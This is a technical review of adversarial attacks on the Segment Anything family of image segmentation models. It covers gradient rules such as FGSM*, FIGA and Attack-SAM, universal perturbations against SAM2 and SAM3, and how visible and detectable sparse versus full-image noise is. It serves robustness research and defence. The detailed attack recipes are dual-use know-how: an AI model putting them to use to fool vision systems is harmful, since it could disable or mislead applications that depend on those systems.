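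Prompts can be ambiguous, since a click on a shirt might mean the shirt or the person wearing it. SAM can therefore return three masks for one prompt, often a whole object, a part and a smaller part, each with an estimate of its IoU. During training, only the best of the three masks counted towards the loss, so the other two could cover other interpretations of the prompt. The loss combined focal loss and Dice loss, as in Wang and Xu's medical networks. The final training collection has 11 million photographs and 1.1 billion masks that SAM itself generated.

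### The rule

FGSM* changes the image X as follows:

X := X − ε · sgn(∇_X ‖σ(SAM(p, X)) − Y‖²)

Here p is the prompt, and SAM(p, X) is the grid of logits that SAM computes for it. The sigmoid σ turns these logits into probabilities. Y is the mask the attacker wants, with a 1 for every pixel in the mask and a 0 for every other pixel. The squared double bars mean the sum of squared differences over all pixels.

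Suppose SAM gives four pixels the probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, so its mask contains the first two. An attacker who wants the mask to contain the last two instead sets Y to (0, 0, 1, 1). The loss is 0.81 + 0.64 + 0.64 + 0.81 = 2.90, and it would be 0 if SAM's probabilities matched Y exactly.

The minus sign makes the step lower this loss, as in any targeted attack. Jankowski and colleagues set ε to 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, so each step changes almost every pixel value by one level. The symbol := means that the new image replaces the old one. The attacker then computes a new gradient and applies the rule again.

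FGSM* is targeted iterated FGSM with a different loss. It uses squared error against the mask Y instead of cross-entropy against the wrong label. In FGSM*, ε is the size of one step, not the limit on the total change. The printed rule omits the clipping after each step. Jankowski and colleagues don't give a cap on the total change, a number of steps or a stopping rule.

The largest change to any pixel value in an image averaged 11.6 levels. Each step can add at most one level, so the attack needed at least 11.6 steps per image on average. The largest change also varied widely between images, so the attack must have run much longer on some than on others.

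### How much each pixel counts

Since the sign function removes any overall scaling of the loss, what matters is how much weight one mask pixel has compared with another. For a pixel with the logit z and the target y, the derivative of the FGSM* loss with respect to the logit is

2 × (σ(z) − y) × σ(z) × (1 − σ(z))

The product of the last two factors is the slope of the sigmoid, which is almost zero at pixels with probabilities near 0 or 1. When the target is 0, the gradient is largest at a probability of two-thirds, or a logit of about 0.69, and shrinks quickly above that.

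Cross-entropy has no such factor, and its derivative is σ(z) − y. *ATTACK-SAM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) avoids the sigmoid. To erase a mask, it minimises the squared distance between each logit and −10, a typical value for background pixels in SAM's output. The derivative is 2 × (z + 10), so it grows with the predicted probability that the pixel belongs to the mask.

Minimising this loss also pulls logits that are already below −10, such as −14, back up towards −10. ClipMSE, a modified version, raises all logits below −10 to −10 before computing the loss, so these pixels no longer affect the gradient. The table compares the four losses for a pixel that the attacker wants to remove from the mask.

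| Loss | Logit −14 | Logit −6 | Logit 1 | Logit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error after the sigmoid (FGSM*) | almost 0 | 0.00001 | 0.287 | 0.005 |
| Cross-entropy | almost 0 | 0.002 | 0.73 | 0.998 |
| Squared error on logits | −8 | 8 | 22 | 32 |
| ClipMSE | 0 | 8 | 22 | 32 |

Under the FGSM* loss, a pixel with a logit of 1 counts about 58 times as much as one with a logit of 6. Under the other losses, the more confident pixel counts about 1.4 times as much as the other. This difference can reverse the direction of a step. It does so, for example, when brightening one input value raises the logit of a pixel at the edge of the mask from 1 to 1.01 and lowers the logits of 20 pixels inside it from 6 to 5.99.

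- With the FGSM* loss, brightening changes the loss by 0.01 × (0.287 − 20 × 0.005), or about +0.002, so the attack darkens the value.
- With cross-entropy, the change is 0.01 × (0.73 − 20 × 0.998), or about −0.19, so the attack brightens it.

FGSM* accepts setbacks at 20 pixels to make progress towards the chosen mask at one. It would therefore tend to start with the pixels Segment Anything is least sure about, often at the edges of the object, and leave the interior, where the model is confident, for later.

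Repeating the step makes up for some of this weakness. SAM computes neighbouring logits from shared features, so an attack on the edge pixels can also lower the logits inside the mask. If an interior logit drops from 6 to 3, its gradient rises to 0.086, about 17 times its earlier value, and the pixel influences the next step much more. Extreme confidence could still block the attack, because in 32-bit arithmetic the sigmoid of a logit above about 17 rounds to exactly 1 and the pixel contributes nothing to the gradient.

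The imbalance is worse when the attacker wants to add pixels to the mask. For a background pixel with a logit of −10 and a target of 1, the FGSM* gradient has a size of only 0.00009, compared with almost 1 for cross-entropy. Suppose a person fills 30% of a photograph, with logits of 6 on the person and −10 everywhere else. If the attacker tries to move the mask from the person to the background, the person contributes 96% of the total gradient at the output and the background only 4%, although the background has more than twice as many pixels. The gradient therefore acts mostly to erase the old mask rather than to draw the new one.

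Jankowski and colleagues don't compare FGSM* with the same attack using cross-entropy or ClipMSE, so their results don't show how much of a drawback this is in practice.

### Photographs of single people

Jankowski and colleagues hand-picked 100 photographs, each showing one person, from SAM's training images, which they expected to give SAM a slight advantage. They gave GroundingDINO each photograph with a single word and passed the box it returned to SAM. The target Y was the inverse of the person's mask, covering the background instead of the person.

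The box stayed fixed throughout, so the attack targeted only SAM, not GroundingDINO. The altered images were made with the word "person" and then tested with "human" and "man". The table gives the IoU between the masks before and after the attack.

| Word | Mean IoU | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| person | 1.4% | 5.2 |
| human | 5.7% | 19.6 |
| man | 3.3% | 12.3 |

On average, almost nothing of the original masks remained. The standard deviations are much larger than the means, which suggests that the attack removed most masks and left a few largely in place. The figures for "human", for instance, would fit about 8 of the 100 photographs keeping an IoU of 73% and the rest falling to zero.

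The tests with "human" and "man" are less demanding than they look, because SAM receives only the box, not the word. If GroundingDINO draws the same box for all three words, SAM returns the same mask. The higher IoU for "human" and "man" probably comes from photographs in which the box moved. These results are evidence that the attack still works after modest changes to the box, but not that it works with a different kind of prompt, such as a click. FIGA, another attack from the same paper that changes far fewer pixels, was more affected by the change of word.

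The experiment also differs from ordinary use of LangSAM because its box is fixed. Ordinarily, GroundingDINO would draw the box from the altered photograph. The noise might cause GroundingDINO to make errors too, or GroundingDINO might draw a slightly different box from which SAM could recover the person.

### Erased or inverted?

The attack's stated goal was to invert the mask, but a low IoU with the old mask doesn't prove that it did. If a person covers 3,000 pixels of a 100 by 100 pixel image, the inverted mask would cover the other 7,000, but a mask covering only some of those 7,000 would also have an IoU of zero with the old mask.

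| Mask after the attack | IoU with the old mask | IoU with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Complete inversion | 0% | 100% |
| Empty | 0% | 0% |
| 500 background pixels | 0% | 7.1% |
| Whole image | 30% | 70% |

A test that measures only the overlap with the old mask would count each of the first three results as a perfect attack. The average of 1.4% rules out that the attack usually expanded the mask to the whole image, but it can't distinguish inversion from removal. The FGSM* loss makes removal the easier outcome. Reporting the IoU with Y as well would have shown which of the two occurred.

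Jankowski and colleagues ran a second test with targets in the shape of written text, which gives better evidence that FGSM* can steer SAM. In the examples they show, SAM's mask forms readable words, which an attack that only erased masks couldn't produce. The attack took many steps, perhaps because the gradient is so weak at confident background pixels, so they ran this test on a smaller scale. They give no success rate, so the test doesn't show how reliably the attack produces such masks.

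### Attack-SAM

Zhang and colleagues had attacked SAM a year earlier. They mainly aimed to erase a mask, and they measured the IoU between SAM's masks for the clean and attacked images. Each prompt was a single random point. They limited the change to 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, using one step of 8 levels for FGSM and ten steps of 2 levels for PGD.

| Loss | Mean IoU after FGSM | Mean IoU after ten-step PGD |
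|---|---|---|
| Squared error on logits | 48.7% | 16.4% |
| ClipMSE | 48.1% | 4.9% |

ClipMSE hardly mattered for a single step but made the iterated attack much stronger. It differs from the unclipped loss only for logits below −10. A single step uses only the gradient at the clean image, where few pixels of the mask could have logits that low. Over ten steps, the attack pushes more logits below −10, and with the unclipped loss, part of each step then goes to pulling them back up.

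In this earlier work, Zhang and colleagues also made SAM produce masks they had chosen. When they replaced −10 with a positive threshold and clipped from above, SAM marked an entire image as one object. They also moved or flipped an existing mask, or made SAM return a circle or a square. Other targets were masks from different photographs, so that a click on a dog produced the outline of a cow.

Traces of the original mask sometimes remained, and small unwanted specks appeared. Moving a mask was harder than copying it to a second place, because the attack also had to remove the original. Like the text examples in the later paper, these are selected pictures without success rates. FGSM* was not the first attack to impose a chosen mask on SAM, though written words are a more intricate target than circles and squares.

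### Accuracy can hide a missing object

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Segment Anything*, tested the largest version of SAM on 11,186 photographs from its training collection. For each photograph, they picked a random annotated mask and a random point inside it. They attacked SAM with its own training loss, a mixture of focal and Dice loss. The ten-step attacks used a step size of one level.

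At a limit of 8 levels, mean pixel accuracy fell from 0.976 on clean images to 0.897 under FGSM and about 0.68 under PGD. These figures make SAM look more robust than it was, because mean pixel accuracy averages the share of the object's pixels inside the mask and the share of background pixels outside it. An empty mask gets all of the background right and none of the object, so it scores 0.5, not far below the PGD result. Under PGD, SAM still got 99.4% of the background right but found only 37.0% of the object.

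The IoU of the object alone gives a clearer picture. On clean images it was 91.1%.

| Limit (levels out of 255) | FGSM | PGD | SegPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75.3% | 70.9% | 76.6% |
| 1 | 70.6% | 66.0% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.9% | 53.5% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 27.8% | 39.9% |
| 8 | 65.1% | 23.5% | 34.7% |

FGSM had most of its effect with a step of half a level. A step 16 times larger removed only another 10 points, while PGD kept improving as the limit rose. For SAM, as for the classifiers discussed earlier, the direction of the first gradient is useful only over a short distance. SegPGD's weighting of correct and wrong pixels had helped against networks with fixed classes, but here SegPGD was weaker than plain PGD.

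Huang and colleagues also tried a squared error loss on 200 road scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset. SAM's IoU for the objects was 59.7% on the clean images.

| Attack, limit of 8 levels | Training loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 44.4% | 35.7% |
| PGD | 19.1% | 10.6% |

Squared error was stronger for FGSM at every limit tested. For PGD, it was weaker at limits of 2 levels or less and stronger at 4 and 8. Wang and Xu had also found that the training loss was not the best for attacking medical networks. Focal loss and Dice loss both give little gradient at pixels that the network labels correctly and with high confidence, which could explain their disadvantage. A comparison with cross-entropy would have tested this explanation more directly.

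### Comparing the three experiments

| Experiment | Prompt | Steps | Limit (levels) | Mean IoU after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Random point | 1 | 8 | 48.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Random point | 10 | 8 | 4.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | Random point | 1 | 8 | 65.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | Random point | 10 | 8 | 23.5% |
| Jankowski and colleagues | Fixed box | Not stated | Not stated | 1.4% |

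FGSM* has the lowest IoU, but the three experiments differ too much to show that it is the strongest attack. It had no stated limit, and its largest change was on average above the 8 levels that the other two experiments allowed. The photographs and prompts also differed. A single large person inside a well-placed box is a different target from whatever lies under a random point, which might be a window or a patch of wall.

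Much of the gap between the two experiments with point prompts probably comes from how they were scored. Huang and colleagues compared every mask that SAM returned with the annotated one and counted the best match, so the attack had to spoil all of them. Zhang and colleagues compared a single mask with SAM's own output for the clean image, so the score before the attack was 100% by definition. They also used a different loss and PGD steps twice as large.

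In both experiments with fixed limits, ten steps did far more damage than one step at the same limit, so the results for FGSM* shouldn't be read as results for plain, single-step FGSM.

### When the attacker doesn't know the prompt

In all three experiments, the attacker computes the gradient using the user's prompt or one close to it. That is a strong assumption when the prompt is a click, which could land anywhere. When Zhang and colleagues made the noise for one random point and tested it with another, mean IoU was 42.3%, compared with 4.9% for a known point. When they averaged the loss over 100 points, the IoU at a new point fell to 12.5%, and with 400 points it fell to 9.7%.

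This takes less computation than it sounds, because SAM's compute-heavy image encoder needs to run only once per step for all the points, while the decoder has to run for each point.

A user who wants a particular object will usually click somewhere on it, so an attacker doesn't need to cover the whole image. In *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, Shen, Li and Wang (2024) chose a rectangle a third as wide and a third as high as the image and averaged ClipMSE over a regular grid of points inside it. They tested the result with a random point in the same rectangle. For comparison, they ran Attack-SAM on the rectangle's centre only. The table gives mean IoU for the smallest version of SAM on 200 photographs.

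| Limit (levels out of 255) | Centre point only | Grid of points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.6% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| 16 | 3.7% | 1.3% |

At 8 levels, noise made for the centre worked nearly as well as noise made for the grid, so the exact position of the click within the rectangle mattered little, but it mattered a great deal at 2 levels. The 8-level result fits those for "human" and "man", where a small change to the box rarely protected the mask from the attack. The 2-level result suggests that those attacks would have worked less well under a tight limit on the noise.

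Not knowing the model's weights is a greater obstacle. Jankowski and colleagues tried two black-box attacks with the word "person". SIMBA, which tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack, left a mean IoU of 67.0%. EBAD, which generates its noise using several other segmentation networks, left 96.0%. The researchers conclude that black-box methods struggle with complex models such as SAM, but note that EBAD works best when the other networks resemble the target. One of the networks they used has 44.5 million parameters, while SAM has 636 million.

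Noise transfers better when the substitute model is closer to the target. Shen and colleagues made their noise on the smallest SAM, which has 91 million parameters and the same general design as the larger ones. At each step, they also randomly strengthened and weakened the image's frequency components to stop the noise from fitting one model too closely. They report that this noise worked against larger versions of SAM and an online segmentation service. EBAD's failure is therefore weak evidence that SAM resists transfer in general. However, both successful tests involved hiding an object, and a chosen mask is harder to transfer. Shen and colleagues report that TAA, an earlier black-box attack that aimed for a mask of a given shape, lost most of its effect on other models.

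### SAM2 and the memory of earlier frames

SAM2 extends SAM to video. The user usually gives a prompt only on the first frame, and the model then follows the object. It stores the prompt, keeps features from several earlier frames in a memory bank, and uses both to segment each new frame. An attack that ruins the mask in a single frame may therefore achieve little, because the model still has good features of the object from other frames.

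Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vanish into Thin Air*, measured the difference with attacks designed for the original SAM. With changes limited to 10 levels, the DarkSAM attack cut SAM's average score by 98% but SAM2's by only 22%. When they computed the noise from the first frame alone and added it to all the others, it had little effect even at 32 levels. Adding noise to a single middle frame also failed.

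Their own attack, UAP-SAM2, is a universal perturbation, meaning that the attacker adds the same noise pattern to every frame of any video. Its loss has three parts. The first makes the model label the object's pixels as background, much like the earlier attacks on SAM. The second moves the image encoder's features away from those of the clean frame, which helps when the prompt is unknown because the encoder doesn't take the prompt as input. The third makes the features of consecutive frames as different as possible, so that the memory bank causes errors instead of correcting them. FGSM* has no equivalent of this third part, because its loss only compares one mask with one target.

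### SAM3 and the presence of a concept

SAM3 accepts a short noun phrase directly and marks every matching object, so it no longer needs GroundingDINO. It first has to decide whether the concept is in the image at all. Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, explain how this decision affects the masks. SAM3 proposes a set of candidates, each with its own mask and logit ℓ, and computes one presence logit p for the phrase. The final score of a candidate is

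s = σ(ℓ) × σ(p)

With the threshold of 0.5 that they used, SAM3 keeps a candidate with a probability of 0.9 and a presence probability of 0.9, because its score is 0.81. If an attack lowers the presence probability to 0.5, the score drops to 0.45 and SAM3 discards the candidate, even though its mask is still perfect. The presence probability also multiplies the score of every other candidate for that phrase, so an attacker can remove objects without changing any mask's shape. An attacker who wants a false mask has to both create the mask and keep its score above the threshold.

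Wang and colleagues' attack, Universal Concept Disruption (UCD), lowers the final scores, shrinks the remaining masks, reduces their overlap with the clean masks and disturbs the image features. With changes limited to 8 levels, a single noise pattern reduced SAM3's average precision for masks from 59.4 to 18.7 out of 100, averaged over five datasets with only 100 images tested from each. Average precision measures how well a model finds the right objects and fits masks to them. DarkSAM, which had nearly destroyed the original SAM's masks, left SAM3's average at 59.5.

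Attacking the presence score alone barely worked, leaving a precision of 57.3, even though that score looks like an off switch. Attacking the candidates' own scores lowered precision to 37.5, and attacking the product of the two scores, which is what the threshold applies to, lowered it to 18.7.

AdvPCS, the attack introduced in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), pulls SAM3's logits for the presence of an object towards a fixed negative value. Attack-SAM did the same with the logits of individual pixels, one stage later in the model. AdvPCS targets text, point and box prompts at once, and gives boxes extra weight because they are the hardest to attack. With text prompts, it reduced SAM3's mean IoU on one set of videos from 68.5% to zero. On DAVIS, a different set of videos, the IoU fell from 69.7% to 7.9% with points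 but only from 88.1% to 41.1% with boxes.

UAP-SAM2, UCD and AdvPCS are all designed to make objects disappear or to spoil their masks, and none steers the model towards a mask the attacker has chosen. Making SAM3 find something that isn't in the picture would be closer to the written words of FGSM*. Wang and colleagues treat that as a separate kind of attack and did not study it.

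## Changing every pixel or only a few

FGSM* changes nearly every pixel value in a photograph, while a sparse attack changes only a few, often by a large amount. Jankowski and colleagues proposed a sparse attack called the Focused Iterative Gradient Attack (FIGA), which they expected to be harder to notice.

An extreme example is the one-pixel attack by Su and colleagues, which Akhtar and Mian (2018) describe in their survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*. The attack starts with 400 candidate changes, each consisting of a pixel's coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. It varies them at random and keeps the variants that fool the network best, using the network's output probabilities but no gradients. Su and colleagues reported success on 70.97% of their test images.

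### How JSMA chooses pixels

FIGA builds on the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. JSMA steers a classifier towards a chosen class. For every input value, it computes how fast each class's score would change, which gives a table of derivatives called the Jacobian. It then rates each value by

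(rise in the target's score) × (combined fall in the other scores)

The rating is zero if brightening the value would lower the target's score or raise the combined score of the others. These ratings form the saliency map. The attack changes the value with the highest rating, recomputes the map and repeats until the network predicts the target or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels.

Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the version that Papernot and colleagues tested picks pixels in pairs. In their example, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes combined, and it fails because the second number is positive. Another has −0.5 and −6, and fails because the first is negative. Their derivatives add up to 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair qualifies, with a rating of 26.55.

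On MNIST, the attack turned each chosen pixel fully white. It reached the target class in 97.10% of attempts, and when it succeeded it changed an average of 32 of the image's 784 pixels. Turning pixels black instead worked only 64.7% of the time.

Searching through pairs takes a lot of computation. An MNIST digit has 306,936 possible pairs, and a colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels has about 5 trillion pairs of values. This is one reason to look for a simpler rule when attacking a model such as SAM.

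### How FIGA works

Each FIGA step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, which compares SAM's mask with the target mask, for every input value.
2. Rank the gradient entries by size, ignoring their signs, and find the k-th largest.
3. Set every smaller entry to zero.
4. Move each remaining value by ε against the sign of its gradient.

Suppose the gradient is (0.5, −0.02, 0.1) and ε is 5. With k = 1, FIGA lowers the first value by 5, and the predicted fall in the loss is 2.5. With k = 2, it also lowers the third value, and the predicted fall is 3.0. Changing all three values gives 3.1, so changing the second value adds little. Under the straight-line approximation, no other choice of k values lowers the loss more for the same step size.

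The approximation is less reliable when the changes are large. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) examines attacks that may change up to k pixels to any value. It finds that the top of the gradient ranking is unreliable on robust ImageNet models. The effect of a pixel the attack has already changed is often a better guide than the predicted gain from changing a new one, so the paper's attack, unlike FIGA, also uses a ranking to decide which pixels to drop.

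The limit k applies to each step, so the total number of changed values can be much larger than k. Jankowski and colleagues describe k as a number of pixels, but their pseudocode ranks gradient entries, and a colour image has three per pixel. If the program follows the pseudocode, their setting of k = 2,653 could change between 885 and 2,653 pixels in one step.

### The two extremes

Jankowski and colleagues say that FIGA is equivalent to JSMA when k = 1 and mirrors FGSM when k covers all the pixels. The second claim is correct for a single step, because part 3 sets no gradient entries to zero and so every value moves by ε, as in FGSM. Repeating this step with the same loss and step size gives FGSM*.

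The first claim doesn't hold for the original JSMA, because the two methods rank values differently. Suppose the attacker wants "dog" from the earlier toy classifier, which gives probabilities of 0.659 for cat, 0.242 for chicken and 0.099 for dog. One pixel has weights of −0.1, −3 and 1 in the cat, chicken and dog logits, and another has weights of −3, 3.5 and 1.

| Weights (cat, chicken, dog) | Loss gradient | JSMA rating |
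|---|---|---|
| −0.1, −3, 1 | −1.69 | 3.1 |
| −3, 3.5, 1 | −2.03 | 0 |

FIGA would choose the second pixel because its gradient is larger, but JSMA would reject it because brightening it raises the combined score of the other two classes. The loss gradient gives more weight to "cat", the more likely of the two classes the attacker wants to avoid, while JSMA counts "cat" and "chicken" equally.

JSMA turned each selected pixel fully white and then removed it from the search, while FIGA moves a value by ε and can later move it again in either direction. Akhtar and Mian describe JSMA as changing one pixel at a time, which fits the general algorithm of 2015 but not the version that Papernot and colleagues tested, which changed pixels in pairs. Jankowski and colleagues cite a 2018 variant by Wiyatno and Xu instead of the original, and don't explain how they adapted a class-based map to SAM's masks.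 It is safer to describe FIGA with k = 1 as a gradient attack, inspired by JSMA, that changes one value at a time.

### The comparison on Segment Anything

Jankowski and colleagues tuned FIGA with an automatic search and chose k = 2,653 and ε = 5. They then tested it on the same photographs and words as FGSM*. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Measure | FGSM* | FIGA |
|---|---|---|
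| MSE | 13 ± 11 | 7 ± 4 |
| Largest change (levels out of 255) | 11.6 ± 8.9 | 254.2 ± 2.4 |
| IoU with the old mask, "person" | 1.4% ± 5.2 | 1.7% ± 2.2 |
| IoU with the old mask, "human" | 5.7% ± 19.6 | 19.0% ± 23.4 |
| IoU with the old mask, "man" | 3.3% ± 12.3 | 19.0% ± 24.3 |

With the original word, the attacks were about equally effective. FIGA made the smaller change by MSE, roughly half that of FGSM*, but its largest change to a single value was about 22 times as big, enough to take that value from almost black to almost white.

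FIGA did worse when the word changed. Its result for "human" is consistent with about 40 photographs regaining an IoU of 48% and the other 60 staying at zero. The figures for FGSM* are consistent with only about 8 photographs recovering, though more completely. SAM receives the box but not the word, so FIGA's noise seems to depend more on the exact box than FGSM*'s does.

The comparison may favour FIGA on MSE, because Jankowski and colleagues don't mention a similar search for the best FGSM* settings. An FGSM* attack that stopped as soon as the mask was gone might have needed less noise. They also say FIGA ran faster than JSMA, but give no times.

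FGSM* changes the whole image and erased almost all of the original masks, and the PGD attack in Attack-SAM erased nearly as much. These results don't support a broader criticism by Liu, Shen and Zhao (2024), who developed another attack on SAM. They say that FGSM and PGD are often ineffective in segmentation because changes to the whole image overlook spatial detail.

FIGA's low MSE is also unusual for a sparse attack. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) compares FGSM on CIFAR-10 with two sparse attacks, JSMA and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that reduces the number of changed pixels. The sparse attacks were targeted, which is harder, and the ranges cover two choices of target. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

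| Attack | Success | Pixels changed | Largest change | Euclidean length | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85% | 99.7% | 0.016 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| JSMA | 98–100% | 7.9–9.8% | 0.90 | 4.95–5.49 | 8.4–13.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner (L0) | 100% | 1.9–2.4% | 0.65–0.71 | 2.10–2.53 | 367–426 |

JSMA changed fewer than a tenth of the pixels, yet its MSE was at least 33 times that of FGSM. It also took more than 400 times as long.

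FIGA may have a lower MSE because it is less sparse than its name suggests. Jankowski and colleagues don't report how many values it changed. Apart from clipping, each changed value must have moved by at least 5 levels, adding at least 25 to the sum of squares. With an MSE of 7, at most 28% of the values could have changed. If every changed value had moved by 255 levels, only about 0.01% would have changed.

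### How far the values moved

If FIGA's ε is also on the 0 to 255 scale, it moves a value by up to 5 levels per step. The published average for its largest change is 254.2 levels, so it would have taken at least 51 steps on average. The corresponding minimum for FGSM* was 11.6 steps.

Most of the FGSM* steps must have cancelled out. For example, a value that goes up in eight steps and down in four ends only 4 levels from where it started. If every value had moved as far as the most-changed value in its photograph, the average MSE would have been 11.6² + 8.9², or about 214, but the reported figure is 13.

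The reported MSE is close to what random directions would produce. If a value goes up or down by one level at random in each of 12 steps, its expected squared change is 12. Out of a million such values, a few hundred would go the same way every time and end 12 levels from the start. The attack's steps followed a gradient, so the similar MSE suggests that the gradient's sign changed often at most values.

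Jankowski and colleagues also give the average "L2 distance" between the original images and the FGSM* images as 3.6. This is almost certainly the root-mean-square change per value, because the square root of the MSE of 13 is 3.6. The usual Euclidean length on the 0 to 255 scale would be about 6,400 for a colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels. For FIGA, the same root-mean-square calculation gives 2.6.

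### Adding random noise

Jankowski and colleagues then added Gaussian noise of increasing strength to the attacked images to see whether SAM would recover the original masks. They expected the noise to weaken both attacks. FIGA did lose its effect abruptly. However, the average FGSM* attack still worked with noise of standard deviation 3.6, the same size as the attack's root-mean-square change, and only much stronger noise restored the masks.

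If SAM were linear, added noise would give neither attack an advantage, because the noise would shift the output by a random amount without changing the shift from the attack. FIGA's weakness must therefore come from the way SAM's response curves, or from FIGA leaving the masks closer to recovery. The tests with other words fit either explanation, since a small change to the box also restored more of the mask under FIGA.

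### Are broad changes easier to see?

Jankowski and colleagues base their case for FIGA on the claim that FGSM's changes are easier to detect because they cover the whole image. They also say that the changes from both attacks are invisible to the human eye. They support this with example pictures but didn't test viewers or run a detector, so their experiments can't show which attack is easier to notice.

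*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that researchers often cite both sparsity and smoothness as desirable for imperceptible changes. These two aims conflict when a sparse attack produces isolated dots.

The viewing experiment by Sen and colleagues allows a rough comparison, based on the panda photograph alone. The median visibility thresholds, expressed as mean squared error (MSE), were about 16 for FGSM noise, 3.6 for changes to the red values of 288 pixels and 1.0 for changes to all three colours of 96 scattered pixels. At the same MSE, the isolated changes were much easier to see.

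FIGA's average MSE of 7 is above both thresholds for isolated changes, while the FGSM* average of 13 is slightly below the threshold for FGSM noise. This is the opposite of what Jankowski and colleagues assumed. But the comparison is weak because they used different photographs and FIGA may have spread its noise over far more values.

Work on other sparse attacks also suggests that large isolated changes stand out. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) compared three ways of limiting the changes. Limiting only the number of changed pixels altered the fewest pixels, but the changes were the easiest to notice. Also capping the size of each change, at 0.05 on a 0 to 1 scale for ImageNet (about 13 levels), still left some visible dots where a colour didn't match its neighbours or the background was plain. Restricting the changes to areas where the eye has trouble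 seeing them made them imperceptible in the examples shown.

SparseFool, another sparse attack, gave similar results. Its changes were invisible or easy to ignore when they affected very few pixels but became noticeable as the number grew, according to the thesis *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022). Capping the change to each pixel value made them less noticeable. On 100 ImageNet photographs, raising the cap above about 25 barely reduced the number of pixels the attack needed. Both this assessment of visibility and Croce and Hein's rely on the researchers' own inspection of images.

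Papernot and colleagues asked 349 participants about original and altered digits. When JSMA had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, participants recognised about 95% of the images as digits and named about 90% correctly, compared with 97.4% and 95.3% for the originals. Above that level, the share named correctly fell to 71%. The researchers concluded that people can't perceive the changes, but they only tested whether participants could still read the digits, which someone can do while noticing white dots around them.

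### Are broad changes easier for software to find?

For some simple detectors, the number of changed values makes no difference if the MSE is the same. In a flat patch, independent FGSM signs raise the mean squared difference between neighbouring pixels by twice the MSE. Isolated sparse changes raise it by the same amount, because each changed pixel alters its difference from the neighbour on each side. If the changes were independent in this way, the increase would be 26 for FGSM* and 14 for FIGA, and FIGA's advantage would come from its lower MSE, not its sparsity.

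Papernot and colleagues detected JSMA with this kind of measure in their 2015 experiments. The sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher for the altered digits than for the originals, but they warn that this may not hold for other images.

Large isolated changes are also easier to filter out. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it. In a flat patch of 120s with a single pixel changed to 255, the middle of the nine values in a 3 by 3 window is 120, so the filter removes the change. After an FGSM step with ε = 2, the patch contains only 118s and 122s, so the filter returns one of these two values instead of the original 120.

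*Feature Squeezing* found median smoothing particularly effective against attacks that limit the number of changed pixels, because it removes isolated black and white dots while keeping edges sharp. An attacker who knows about the filter can include it when computing the attack, and *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that this required no more distortion. Jankowski and colleagues tested only added noise. A median filter would probably work better against FIGA than against FGSM*, unless FIGA's changes are clustered. A change that fills five of the nine pixels in a window can survive the filter.

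Detectors that use a network's internal features might depend less on how the changes are spread over the image. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a set of clean ones, testing how widely the features vary across the batch and how they respond to small random noise. With changes limited to 4 levels, it detected attacked batches of only ten images almost every time. Because these attacks could change each value only slightly, the result doesn't show how well the test would detect large changes to a few pixels. The test also applies to a whole batch and doesn't identify which images are adversarial.

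### Between the two extremes

An attacker can limit the ℓ₁ norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values. Under a linear approximation, the most effective attack within this limit changes the value with the largest gradient as much as possible, so ℓ₁ attacks tend to make a few large changes. An attacker can also limit the change to each value at the same time, as Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested in *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*

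The researchers kept the limit on the total change and added a cap on the change to each value. Across 18 combinations of attack, normally trained classifier and dataset, caps of 32 levels or less preserved a median of 97% of the original success rate. The largest change fell by a median of 80%, and the effective number of changed values nearly tripled.

In one ImageNet test, capping the change to each value at 4 levels lowered the attack's success rate only from 89.0% to 85.0%. LPIPS, a learned measure of image difference, fell by 68%, though Shirian and colleagues caution that a lower LPIPS doesn't prove that people can't see the change. When they compared attacks with the same total change, the cap reduced the typical largest change from about 117 levels to 4 and raised the effective number of changed values from 215 to 1,770. That is still only about 1% of the image's values, so an attack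 can avoid very large changes without changing as many values as FGSM does.

An attack succeeds much more often if the cap is applied while it runs rather than afterward. On CIFAR-10, one attack succeeded 92.2% of the time when changes were capped at 16 levels from the start, but 46.7% of the time when larger changes were cut to 16 levels after it finished. For another attack, the rates were 91.9% and 3.8%.

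The results were less consistent for classifiers that had been trained to resist attack. Against two classifiers trained under a max norm limit, one of the attacks stayed within 5% of its original success rate only with no limit on how much it could change a pixel. Such training teaches a network to withstand small changes to every pixel, so large changes to a few pixels may fool it more easily. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) had also found that training under a max norm limit gave no significant protection against its sparse attack.
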